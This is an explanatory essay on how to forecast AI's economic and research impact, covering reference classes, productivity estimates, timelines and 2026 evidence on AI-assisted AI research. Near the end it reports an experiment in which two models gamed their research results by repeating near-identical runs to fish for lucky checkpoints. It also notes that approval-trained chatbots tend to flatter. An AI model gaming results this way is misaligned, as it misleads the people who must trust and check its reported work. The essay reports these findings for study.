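Other sceptics expect AI's progress itself to slow down, and they cite earlier plateaus, such as the one in the airspeed record for aircraft. Alexander accepts that example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted the plateau from its causes.

The space programme is a more striking case. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how it would have looked to an intelligent person in the 1960s. NASA put a person in space three years after its creation in 1958 and landed people on the moon by the end of the 1960s. Its share of the federal budget grew from 0.1% to 1% in three years, then to roughly 4% in the next four. Anyone extending that trend would have expected bases on the moon. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. No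 one has walked on the moon since 1972.

Carlini compares the recent progress of AI companies to the moon landings. The most expensive training run of 2019 cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and five years later the largest cost tens of millions. In both cases engineers got quick results by spending much more each year, which nobody can do indefinitely. But the moon landings brought in no money, so they depended on taxpayers' continued support, while AI companies sell their product and their revenue has grown very quickly. The comparison would become stronger if that revenue stopped growing while the cost of training kept rising.

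AI itself also has a long record of failed promises. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, later disappointed researchers too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to the magazine Prospect. Hinton was clearly wrong about the jobs, but the hiring figures are much weaker evidence that he was wrong about how well AI would read scans, because hospitals may want more radiologists when each scan becomes cheaper to read.

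Carlini once believed that language models would fade as expert systems had. Until about 2021 he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs, but he has since said he was wrong. He now distinguishes between limits that follow from physics and limits that people only assume. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. He therefore asks doubters to name in advance a specific thing that such models will never do, and to change their minds if a model does it. He still expects some obstacle to stop the exponential growth, but says he has "no earthly idea" what it will be.

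### Trends that outlasted forecasts of their end

People who expect rapid change cite cases where forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend would slow. According to Alexander, the International Energy Agency predicted every year in its main report, the *World Energy Outlook*, that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would decline more slowly, but they kept dropping at the same pace. South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

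Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a case that Alexander doesn't mention. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, who may have fitted more logistic curves than anyone else, fitted one to the growth of internet use and expected use to stabilise at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. Modis had described his figure as notional, but his error is instructive because internet use had an obvious upper limit of 100%, and knowing that limit was not enough to tell him where growth would stop.

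In these cases, existing trends continued. Some forecasters expect more than a continued trend from AI, because they think it resembles technologies that help to improve themselves. Carlini's examples are computer chips, which engineers use to design better chips, and precision tools. A machine accurate to a centimetre can't make parts accurate to a nanometre, but it can make a slightly more accurate machine, which can then make an even more accurate one. AI models share this feature to some extent, because they already write code and training data for their successors.

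The boldest comparison is with the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth sped up. Before about 1700, the world economy grew by perhaps 0.1% a year, doubling about every 700 years. Over the past century it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that growth has sped up like this twice, with the spread of farming and then with industry, and could do so again.

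Two events make a very small reference class, and the base rate depends on whether one counts by years or by doublings of world output. Two events in about 10,000 years is 0.2% per decade. But world output has doubled only about 15 times since farming began, roughly half of them since 1700. Two events in 15 doublings is 13% per doubling, or about 6% per decade at today's growth rate. A forecaster could defend either method, but the resulting rates differ by a factor of nearly 30.

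Sceptics can also cite the Industrial Revolution. According to an IMF (2025) article, railways, steam power and later information technology inspired hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, so people should be wary of extreme predictions. Britain's growth in 1800 was slow by modern standards, but over 300 years the Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion in growth. Both descriptions are accurate, so a forecaster who cites it also has to say how far ahead the forecast reaches.

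### Social media

A third comparison is with the harm done by social media. People who expect AI products to repeat it point to a similar business incentive. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and OpenAI has been testing advertisements. Advertisers pay for attention, so a company that depends on them gains from keeping people on the app. Chatbots that learn from users' approval also tend to flatter, much as a social feed learns to show whatever people click on.

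Chatbots are less like social networks in what keeps people using them. Someone who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay, while someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini loses a chat history. ChatGPT's rapid loss of market share suggests that switching is easy. An extra hour of scrolling also costs a social network almost nothing, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so a user on a flat monthly subscription is more profitable if they finish quickly. If advertising came to pay for most chatbot use, and answers became very cheap to produce, the incentives would look much more like Instagram's.

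AI's harms may also differ in kind from those of social media. Social media put people in front of an audience and let them compare themselves with one another. A chatbot conversation is usually private, and the worrying cases so far involve people who treat a chatbot as a companion or whose delusions it encourages. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that many people, themselves included, had anticipated mental health problems by analogy with social media. They added that expecting problems is much easier than predicting which ones will appear or how to avoid them. The widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised by the time they wrote.

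Social media alone is also a reference class of one, and researchers still dispute its effects. A larger class might include novels, comic books, television and video games, all of which caused alarm. Most of those alarms now look exaggerated. But including only cases that people worried about too much would bias the comparison towards optimism, just as using social media alone biases it towards pessimism. Studying AI's users directly, as in the AI100 experiment with chatbots that agree with people, will probably provide the best evidence about AI's harms, and it doesn't require a comparison with earlier technologies.

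### Testing the choice of cases

People can support opposing forecasts by choosing examples after the fact. When a forecast compares AI with earlier technologies, it helps to ask whether the list includes failures, whether the older cases share the cause of the AI trend, and whether the forecaster chose the comparison group before knowing what it would show.

Alexander's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" openly collects only mistakes, so it can't show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong. If forecasters had predicted 100 plateaus and 80 had arrived on time, the other 20 would still make an impressive list. The list also omits a famous success. In 1956 Hubbert, whose forecast for world oil failed, predicted that oil production in the United States would peak by about 1970. It did, and production did not exceed that peak until 2018.

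The list also has fewer independent cases than it seems from the charts. Twenty wrong solar forecasts that one agency made with similar methods are closer to one mistake than to twenty. The agency can also reply that its main scenarios were never predictions, because they assume that governments will do only what they have already announced.

Alexander's cases don't share a cause with AI either. Solar panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, and birth rates fall for social reasons. But in each case, experts looked at a steep trend, felt that it couldn't go on, and predicted that it would start to level off right away. The list is therefore evidence against that habit, but not against a forecast that derives a slowdown from a shortage of chips or money, as Whitfill and colleagues did.

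Predictions of accelerating progress have also failed. Fisher and Severini cite the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to technology and even to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A fair list of failed forecasts should include Adams as well as the solar forecasters.

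The omission of failures from the sceptics' list is easier to miss. Electricity, computers and the internet all ended up changing the world. A list of only successful technologies can help estimate how long success takes, but not how likely AI is to succeed, and it may make large eventual effects look more certain than they are. A list drawn up in, say, 1965 would have included failures such as supersonic passenger flight and cheap nuclear power.

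The comparison also depends on which successful technologies are chosen. The economist Krugman thinks commentators rely too heavily on electrification, though it is a good example, and he would give equal weight to two other episodes. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Electrification alone suggests that gains are slow but large. The three cases together support a less definite lesson, that large gains may not require a breakthrough and that those from a breakthrough may soon run out.

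Electrification is a better comparison on both cause and timing. Narayanan and Kapoor can explain why it was slow. Firms had to reorganise, as they still have to do to use AI. Economists also used electrification to explain why computers were not yet raising productivity, and Krugman notes that it helped them predict the delayed payoff that followed. No other comparison has had this kind of success with a technology outside its original class. However, the early end of the computer boom shows that electrification was a poor guide to the size of the gains.

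Failed promises about AI are the weakest evidence of all. People remember Minsky's and Hinton's mistakes because both men were famous. The people who said AI would never do something that it then did are less well known, but Carlini's confession suggests that there are many of them. Counting both kinds of error would show that experts predict AI badly, but would give no clear hint about whether their next forecast will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

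### A systematic survey of sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to build a class more carefully. It gathered nearly 40 historical trends, including the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic, the power of explosives and the temperatures at which superconductors work. It then looked for *discontinuities*, or sudden jumps far above the earlier trend, and measured each in years of progress at the old rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the expected record by 600 metres, the jump would count as 120 years.

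Ten events, including the atomic bomb and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, were jumps of more than 100 years' progress. Many of the trends cover centuries, so the chance of such a jump in a given trend in a given year is very small. The survey probably overstates even this rate, because the researchers chose some trends after people suggested that a jump had happened there. A jump may also have little practical effect at first. The telegraph cable failed within weeks, and the *Great Eastern*, a ship far larger than any before it, lost money carrying passengers.

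The survey is evidence against forecasts that depend on a leap, such as an AI going from office assistant to superhuman scientist in one release. It has little bearing on forecasts that only assume the present trend will continue. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about 2.25 times that of Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier. If the horizon normally doubles every seven months, that is about eight months of progress, which put the model roughly five months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counted only jumps that were at least ten years ahead. At this rate, a ten-year jump would mean a horizon more than 100,000 times longer than expected, so AI could change the world very quickly without ever producing a discontinuity by this definition.

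### Loose appeals to the outside view

Most comparisons between AI and older technologies fall well short of what Flyvbjerg does with tram lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, complained about this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He had been enthusiastic about the outside view after studying research on unusually accurate forecasters. He then noticed that people, himself included, used the phrase for almost anything, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or adjusting an estimate by gut feeling to correct for a bias. Sometimes they only meant that a claim sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

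He worries that people trust the looser practices because they share a name with reference-class forecasting, which has done well in tests. Nobody has shown the same for rejecting ideas that sound strange. He quotes someone who said that people must rely on outside views because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from human-level AI to something far more capable. He thinks that is backwards, since the outside view works best where there are many past cases. He recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method, such as "reference class", "analogy" or "trend extrapolation".

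Dropping the phrase altogether may go too far, because reasoning from past patterns differs from reasoning from how something works. But his distinction between a reference class and an analogy is useful. An analogy rests on fewer cases, which resemble the new case less closely. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. A new tram line doesn't, so earlier tram lines are a reference class for it. AI does, even though electricity, the internet and the car differ greatly among themselves, because none of them could do part of the research needed to improve itself, and forecasts of rapid change depend on that ability. By this standard, electricity, solar power, the moon landings and social media are all analogies for AI.

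### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose a single class can combine several. Suppose the question is whether AI will at least double the growth rate of the world economy by 2040, and that three classes suggest the following probabilities, all invented:

- 5%, from general-purpose technologies such as electricity
- 1%, from expensive efforts that lost their funding, such as the moon landings
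- 40%, from changes in the pace of growth, such as the Industrial Revolution

The forecast is the average of the three, weighted by how well the forecaster thinks each class fits AI. The last column of the table uses another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, with the same weights. With equal weights, the odds are 0.053, 0.010 and 0.667, and the cube root of their product is 0.071, which is a probability of about 7%.

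| Weight on electricity | Weight on moon landings | Weight on Industrial Revolution | Simple average | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 29% | 21% |

The highest forecast is seven times the lowest, although all six use the same three classes and the same three probabilities. Nearly all of the variation in the simple average comes from the weight on the Industrial Revolution. Moving ten points of weight from electricity to the Industrial Revolution adds 3.5 percentage points to the forecast, while moving ten points from electricity to the moon landings subtracts only 0.4. The sceptics' disagreement over whether AI will spread slowly or stall therefore hardly matters for this question, though it would matter a great deal for a forecast of how many offices will use AI in 2040.

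A forecaster can set the weights partly by judging how well each class would have predicted what has already happened. A forecaster might start with equal weights at the beginning of 2026. By August the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had more than tripled. Suppose the chance of that was 20% if AI is like electricity, 10% if it is like the moon programme and 60% if it is like the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying the weights by these chances and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives new weights of 22%, 11% and 67%, which raise the average from 15% to 28%.

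Economic growth in the United States was still average in the spring of 2026, which is evidence in the opposite direction. If the chance of average growth was 90% under each of the first two classes and 60% under the third, the weights become 29%, 14% and 57%, and the forecast falls to 24%. A forecaster who thinks even a new Industrial Revolution would not yet have shown up in the growth figures would use 90% for the third class too and stay at 28%.

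## From what AI can do to what it changes

Comparisons with earlier technologies mostly ignore what AI itself can do. Economists can instead start from the tasks AI performs and estimate how much it lowers production costs. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in April 2024.

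### Acemoglu's estimate

The method relies on a result by the economist Charles Hulten about *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When a technology makes some activities cheaper, total factor productivity rises by those activities' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. If activities worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%.

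Acemoglu took his inputs from existing research:

1. Language models could substantially speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023).
2. Only 23% of those tasks would be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated this for computer vision, and Acemoglu assumed that it held for language models too. The affected share of the economy is therefore 20% × 23% = 4.6%.
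3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, the average from an experiment on professional writing and another on customer support.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost, so the total saving is 27% × 57% = 15.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes this figure from the first draft. A slightly lower labour share in a later version reduced the estimate to 0.66%.

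Erdil repeats the calculation with rounder numbers and gets 0.8%. He multiplies a labour saving of 30% by a labour share of 50% to get a total saving of 15%, almost the same as Acemoglu's. His final figure differs because he converts the 15% fall in cost into a 17.6% gain in productivity (1/0.85 is 1.176) before multiplying by 4.6%. Hulten's result uses the saving itself, which would give 0.69%, so 0.7% is the more faithful figure.

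Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments measured tasks that are easy to learn, with answers anyone can check. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI has less to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered his estimate to 0.53%. METR's 2026 results fit this concern, since models did far worse on work that requires judgement than on work a program can score.

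Other researchers have put newer numbers into the same formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and forecasts a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. The formula gives much larger gains with the made-up inputs in the last three rows.

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
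|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% |

The scenario in the last row would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. This figure is approximate because Hulten's result is exact only for small changes. The scenario in the second row requires only that AI become cheap enough to use on most of the tasks it could already help with in 2023.

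*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper is presented as an account of AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the channels that could matter most, such as the creation of new tasks. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the 0.7% figure, but the figure is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would add if it spread and did not improve.

### Tasks missing from the list

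Erdil accepts the estimate for a technology he calls "LLMs, but better". He rejects it as a ten-year forecast because he expects AI to do many things by then that it cannot do at all now, and no study of present uses can put a value on those.

He gives examples of economists and others who made this mistake. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that what computers could do depended on whether programmers could write rules for every contingency. Over the next decade, computers learned from examples to do things nobody could write rules for. Later, a school of economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions. That description suited the systems of the mid-2010s, but it soon became too narrow with the arrival of language models that write and program.

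His most striking example is a table that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. It lists things AI could do then, such as tagging faces in photographs, deciding on loan applications and predicting whether someone would click on an advertisement. It leaves out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics. Applying Acemoglu's method to Ng's table would have counted loan officers as exposed but not programmers, whose employers now provide much of AI companies' revenue.

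Erdil selected these cases because they turned out wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Frey and Osborne's paper also supports a different lesson from the one he draws. They underestimated what computers would be able to do, yet they put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, far fewer than half of those jobs had disappeared. Their view of the effects has so far proved too dramatic, which shows how loosely job losses are connected to what the technology can do.

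### A measure of paid work

Erdil also warned in March 2025 against extending scores on remote-work benchmarks in a straight line, because benchmark scores do not rise that way. He said current AI would score very poorly on any good benchmark of remote work, so a straight line could put success decades or centuries away.

Seven months later Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published such a benchmark, the *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including design, video, architecture and data work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

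The score rose from one project in 40 to two in five in about 13 months. A forecaster who had only the first score could have called remote work safe for a generation. An exponential forecast would have been too high, since another rise of the same proportion would take the score to nearly 700%.

The new score also changes the result of Acemoglu's formula. Erdil's second essay cites an estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, and wages are about 60% of GDP. If freelance projects were typical of that work, AI could now do 41% of it, which is work worth about 11% of GDP. At a saving of 80%, productivity would rise by about 9%, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure.

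The actual gain will be much smaller in the near term, because the index omits much of what a job involves. It excludes projects that require conversation with the client, teamwork or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded. Each project comes with a written brief, whereas office workers spend much of their time finding out what somebody wants. Workers are also responsible for their results, while a client who uses an AI with a 41% success rate has to check all of its work to find what succeeded.

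The success rate also depends on the model. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for everyday office work, scored about 21%, as did GPT-6 Astra. A company that adopted Opus 5.5 would get half the headline success rate.

### From the human brain to a date

For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the fact that human brains do them. Four things should be enough to build a machine that matches the brain on a given task. The quantities are in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

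- about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run it, his estimate of the brain's computing power
- about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
- as much training data as a person takes in over those years
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search

In 2025 AI companies already had the first three for most tasks, so Erdil asks how much computing it will take to find the missing algorithm. He estimates that people had already used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, and he assumes the answer is equally likely to lie in any tenfold step between that and evolution's 10⁴⁵. From 10³⁰ there are 15 such steps. He expects total computing to grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which covers three of them, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this in case his reasoning is wrong, which gives a 10%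 chance of human-level AI by 2030.

Changing the starting point has little effect, since starting from 10²⁶ FLOP leaves 19 steps and gives a final figure of 8%. The assumption that all the steps are equally likely matters more, and its only basis is that we don't know which steps are more likely. Researchers choose what to try, whereas evolution searched blindly, so someone might put the maximum at 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which would give 15% after the halving.

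A more basic weakness is that the argument treats all computing as search. Companies use most of their computing power to train and run models they already know how to build, which is unlike testing a new kind of brain. Halving the result is also arbitrary, and Erdil thinks the true chance is higher, because a company can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computing power for training. The argument is a good reply to anyone who considers human-level AI by 2030 almost impossible, but it is too imprecise to separate a 5% chance from a 30% chance.

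### Erdil's case for decades

Seven weeks later, Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* against the many people in AI who expect transformation within a few years. Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people can do remotely, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

He first asked which trend to extend. Extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would put full automation a century or more away. Enthusiasts usually extrapolate from how intelligent AI seems, but nobody knows how intelligent it must seem before it can do everyone's job. He instead chose the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI.

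He estimated that people are paid about $20 trillion a year worldwide for remote work. If Nvidia's sales kept growing at a constant percentage rate, they would reach that level in seven to eight years. But since early 2023, annual sales had been rising by a roughly constant $80 billion each year, and at that pace they would take some 250 years to reach it. He rejected both projections and thought it most plausible that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with every doubling of sales. Sales at the time were about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first doubling took a year, the seventh would take eight and a half, and all seven would take 26.

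His precedent for a slowdown is the revenue of internet companies. It doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since then it has doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation.

Erdil also expects AI to lose its speed advantage. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but AI agents were less than ten times faster at the research tasks they did in 2025. If the trend continues, AI will need about as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips matched about four million brains at the end of 2024. He calculated that matching everyone's brains would take about 20 years of falling chip prices and spending of up to $10 trillion a year.

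The revenue threshold is the weakest part of this argument because it assumes that companies will pay as much for AI as they paid the people it replaced. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, its revenue would be only $2 trillion when automation was complete, a level it would reach more than three doublings sooner. Nvidia's sales also measure what companies spend on AI, not the value they get from it. The slowdown he expected has not yet come at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. This does not contradict his prediction, which was only that yearly doubling would not last eight years.

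### Unknown thresholds

Erdil's remark about seeming intelligent applies to nearly every curve in AI forecasting. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, develops the point. It accepts that people can often predict how high a steady line will be in a year or two, but they want to know what will happen when it gets there. Its example is *perplexity*, which, like loss, measures a model's errors in predicting text. A researcher can forecast next year's perplexity but can't say how well a model with that perplexity will play chess without building it and playing against it.

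The argument is easy to make against perplexity, which has no obvious connection to any practical skill. It is weaker against time horizons, which are measured in hours of human work, and weaker still against the Remote Labor Index. The thresholds are easier to guess when a measure is closer to real work, but nobody knows what time horizon would let AI run a research project, or what score on the index would lead firms to stop hiring.

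The argument also counts against confident reassurance, because if nobody knows where the dangerous point on the curve lies, nobody can be sure that the next model is safely below it. According to the page, the book includes only the predictions its authors consider easy, and it gives no date.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much forecasters agree about what would follow if AI reached a given capability. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study from August 2025 with eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on other questions. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on open-ended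 research projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed about the effects on society. They forecast outcomes such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving within a single year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The specialists' median was above 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking both groups to assume the threefold acceleration did not close the gap. Among these 18 people, a very small sample, agreement about AI's abilities came with almost no agreement about its consequences.

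### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

One reason for such disagreement is that a technology can work for decades before it changes much. The economic historian Paul David explained how this happened with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't supply half until around 1920.

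In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The first owners to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little money. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others, and builders could put up lighter, single-story factories. But these changes required a new building, and an owner with a working steam factory had little reason to tear it down. In the 1920s, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David attributed about half of that increase to the spread of small motors.

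A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every job and approval unchanged resembles the factory with one big motor. The comparison has limits, since software needs no new building and a new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, though most people still work for existing firms.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why official statistics might show productivity falling before it rises. Reorganising a business takes money and staff time, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as output. Suppose a firm with 100 staff sells $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten staff redesign its work around AI and annual sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. In the third year, all 100 serve customers again and sales rise to $11 million, so measured productivity rises by 22%. The fall is misleading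 because the firm was building something valuable in those two years, and the rise is misleading because part of it is the return on that investment. When the researchers counted the hidden investment that accompanied computers, they estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures implied.

The J-curve would explain why the AI100 panel found so little trace of AI in economic data, but a technology that never pays off would produce the same dip. A forecaster can distinguish the two only by checking whether firms that reorganised early have begun to earn more than similar firms that didn't.

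### Bottlenecks that move

Reorganisation can also fail to help if another part of the work limits the overall speed. Suppose a research project needs 20 weeks of analysis and writing and 20 weeks in the laboratory. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the project takes 22 weeks instead of 40. Speeding them up further can save at most two more weeks.

Scientists seem to have this problem. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would make them about 18% more productive if they used all the saved time well. But 41% also said that they had more untested hypotheses waiting than before, against about 25% who had fewer. AI had made ideas easier to produce, while experiments took as long as ever. The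 hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's experiment were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

Published discoveries give a more direct measure. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public data in August and found that people were discovering security flaws in software much faster than before. Mathematical results had sped up somewhat, though they are harder to count. The mathematics data also predate the wave of AI proofs that autumn. The discovery of better solutions to optimisation problems had not sped up dramatically. AI companies may have made other discoveries that they haven't published.

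People can check a security flaw or a proof on a computer within hours, which may be why AI's effect appeared first in security and mathematics. A new drug still needs years of trials, so forecasts of AI's effects on medicine depend less on how capable the next model is than on how many trials hospitals can run.

### AI research by AI

AI research has few such delays, because most of the experiments run on computers. If AI could do the research, its abilities might all improve faster, and a forecast that extended the old pace would be too low. In the autumn of 2026 several organisations published evidence on whether this has started.

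By November, OpenAI's agents had at least doubled their success rate on several-hour research tasks since March, but the company reported that the rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the agents' help. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, that implies the agents make each remaining person at least two-thirds more productive.

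Use has also grown rapidly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), each researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Models improved much less. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14, although most of the extra agent work is too recent to have affected released models.

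OpenAI had predicted something like this in September. It expected that as agents took over more of the work, the tasks they did worst would take up more of people's time and limit the overall pace. The supply of computing power might also limit it. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents did.

Google DeepMind measured its overall pace of progress and found no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that the model's documentation lists both of the company's warning thresholds for automated research as not reached. But in late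 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing later models, or using a looser definition.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a better method for later training. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

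Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of handing the research to a model. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably memorised the human paper. Owen and Bye still consider progress exceptionally fast, and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

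A case study in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives similar evidence. Agents did the engineering on two open research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both papers. These results are all consistent if AI now does much of the labour in AI research while people supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but pre-training researchers said they had developed some of the main ideas for GPT-6.2 in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

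Anthropic is the clearest case of acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's measure of the speed-up is 1.9 times the earlier pace for Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it includes every developer's models. METR thinks about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from the use of AI, but is very uncertain. In informal polls described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff said AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, but they need not contradict a doubling, because working 12 times as fast on 55% of the work, with no gain on the rest, doubles the overall pace.

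A one-time doubling of the pace of AI progress is also different from an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. Suppose AI's capability had been doubling every six months. If AI assistance doubles the pace once, capability then doubles every three months and grows 16-fold a year instead of fourfold. If instead each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, because better AI does better research, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8, and infinitely many would fit into 30 months. Some physical limit would stop this, but perhaps not before AI had become far more capable than people.

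Measurements of a single speed-up can't show which of these is happening. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated in September that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By that calculation, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 1% or 2%, and the total would stop at 11% to 12.5%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI helps more than that, although new tools could produce a large one-off gain even if the loop is weak. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the following 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

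## How forecasts made by extending trends have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of runaway AI progress, but people have also extended trends to predict test scores, revenue and specific achievements for 2025 and 2026. Several of them wrote down numerical forecasts and later graded them.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

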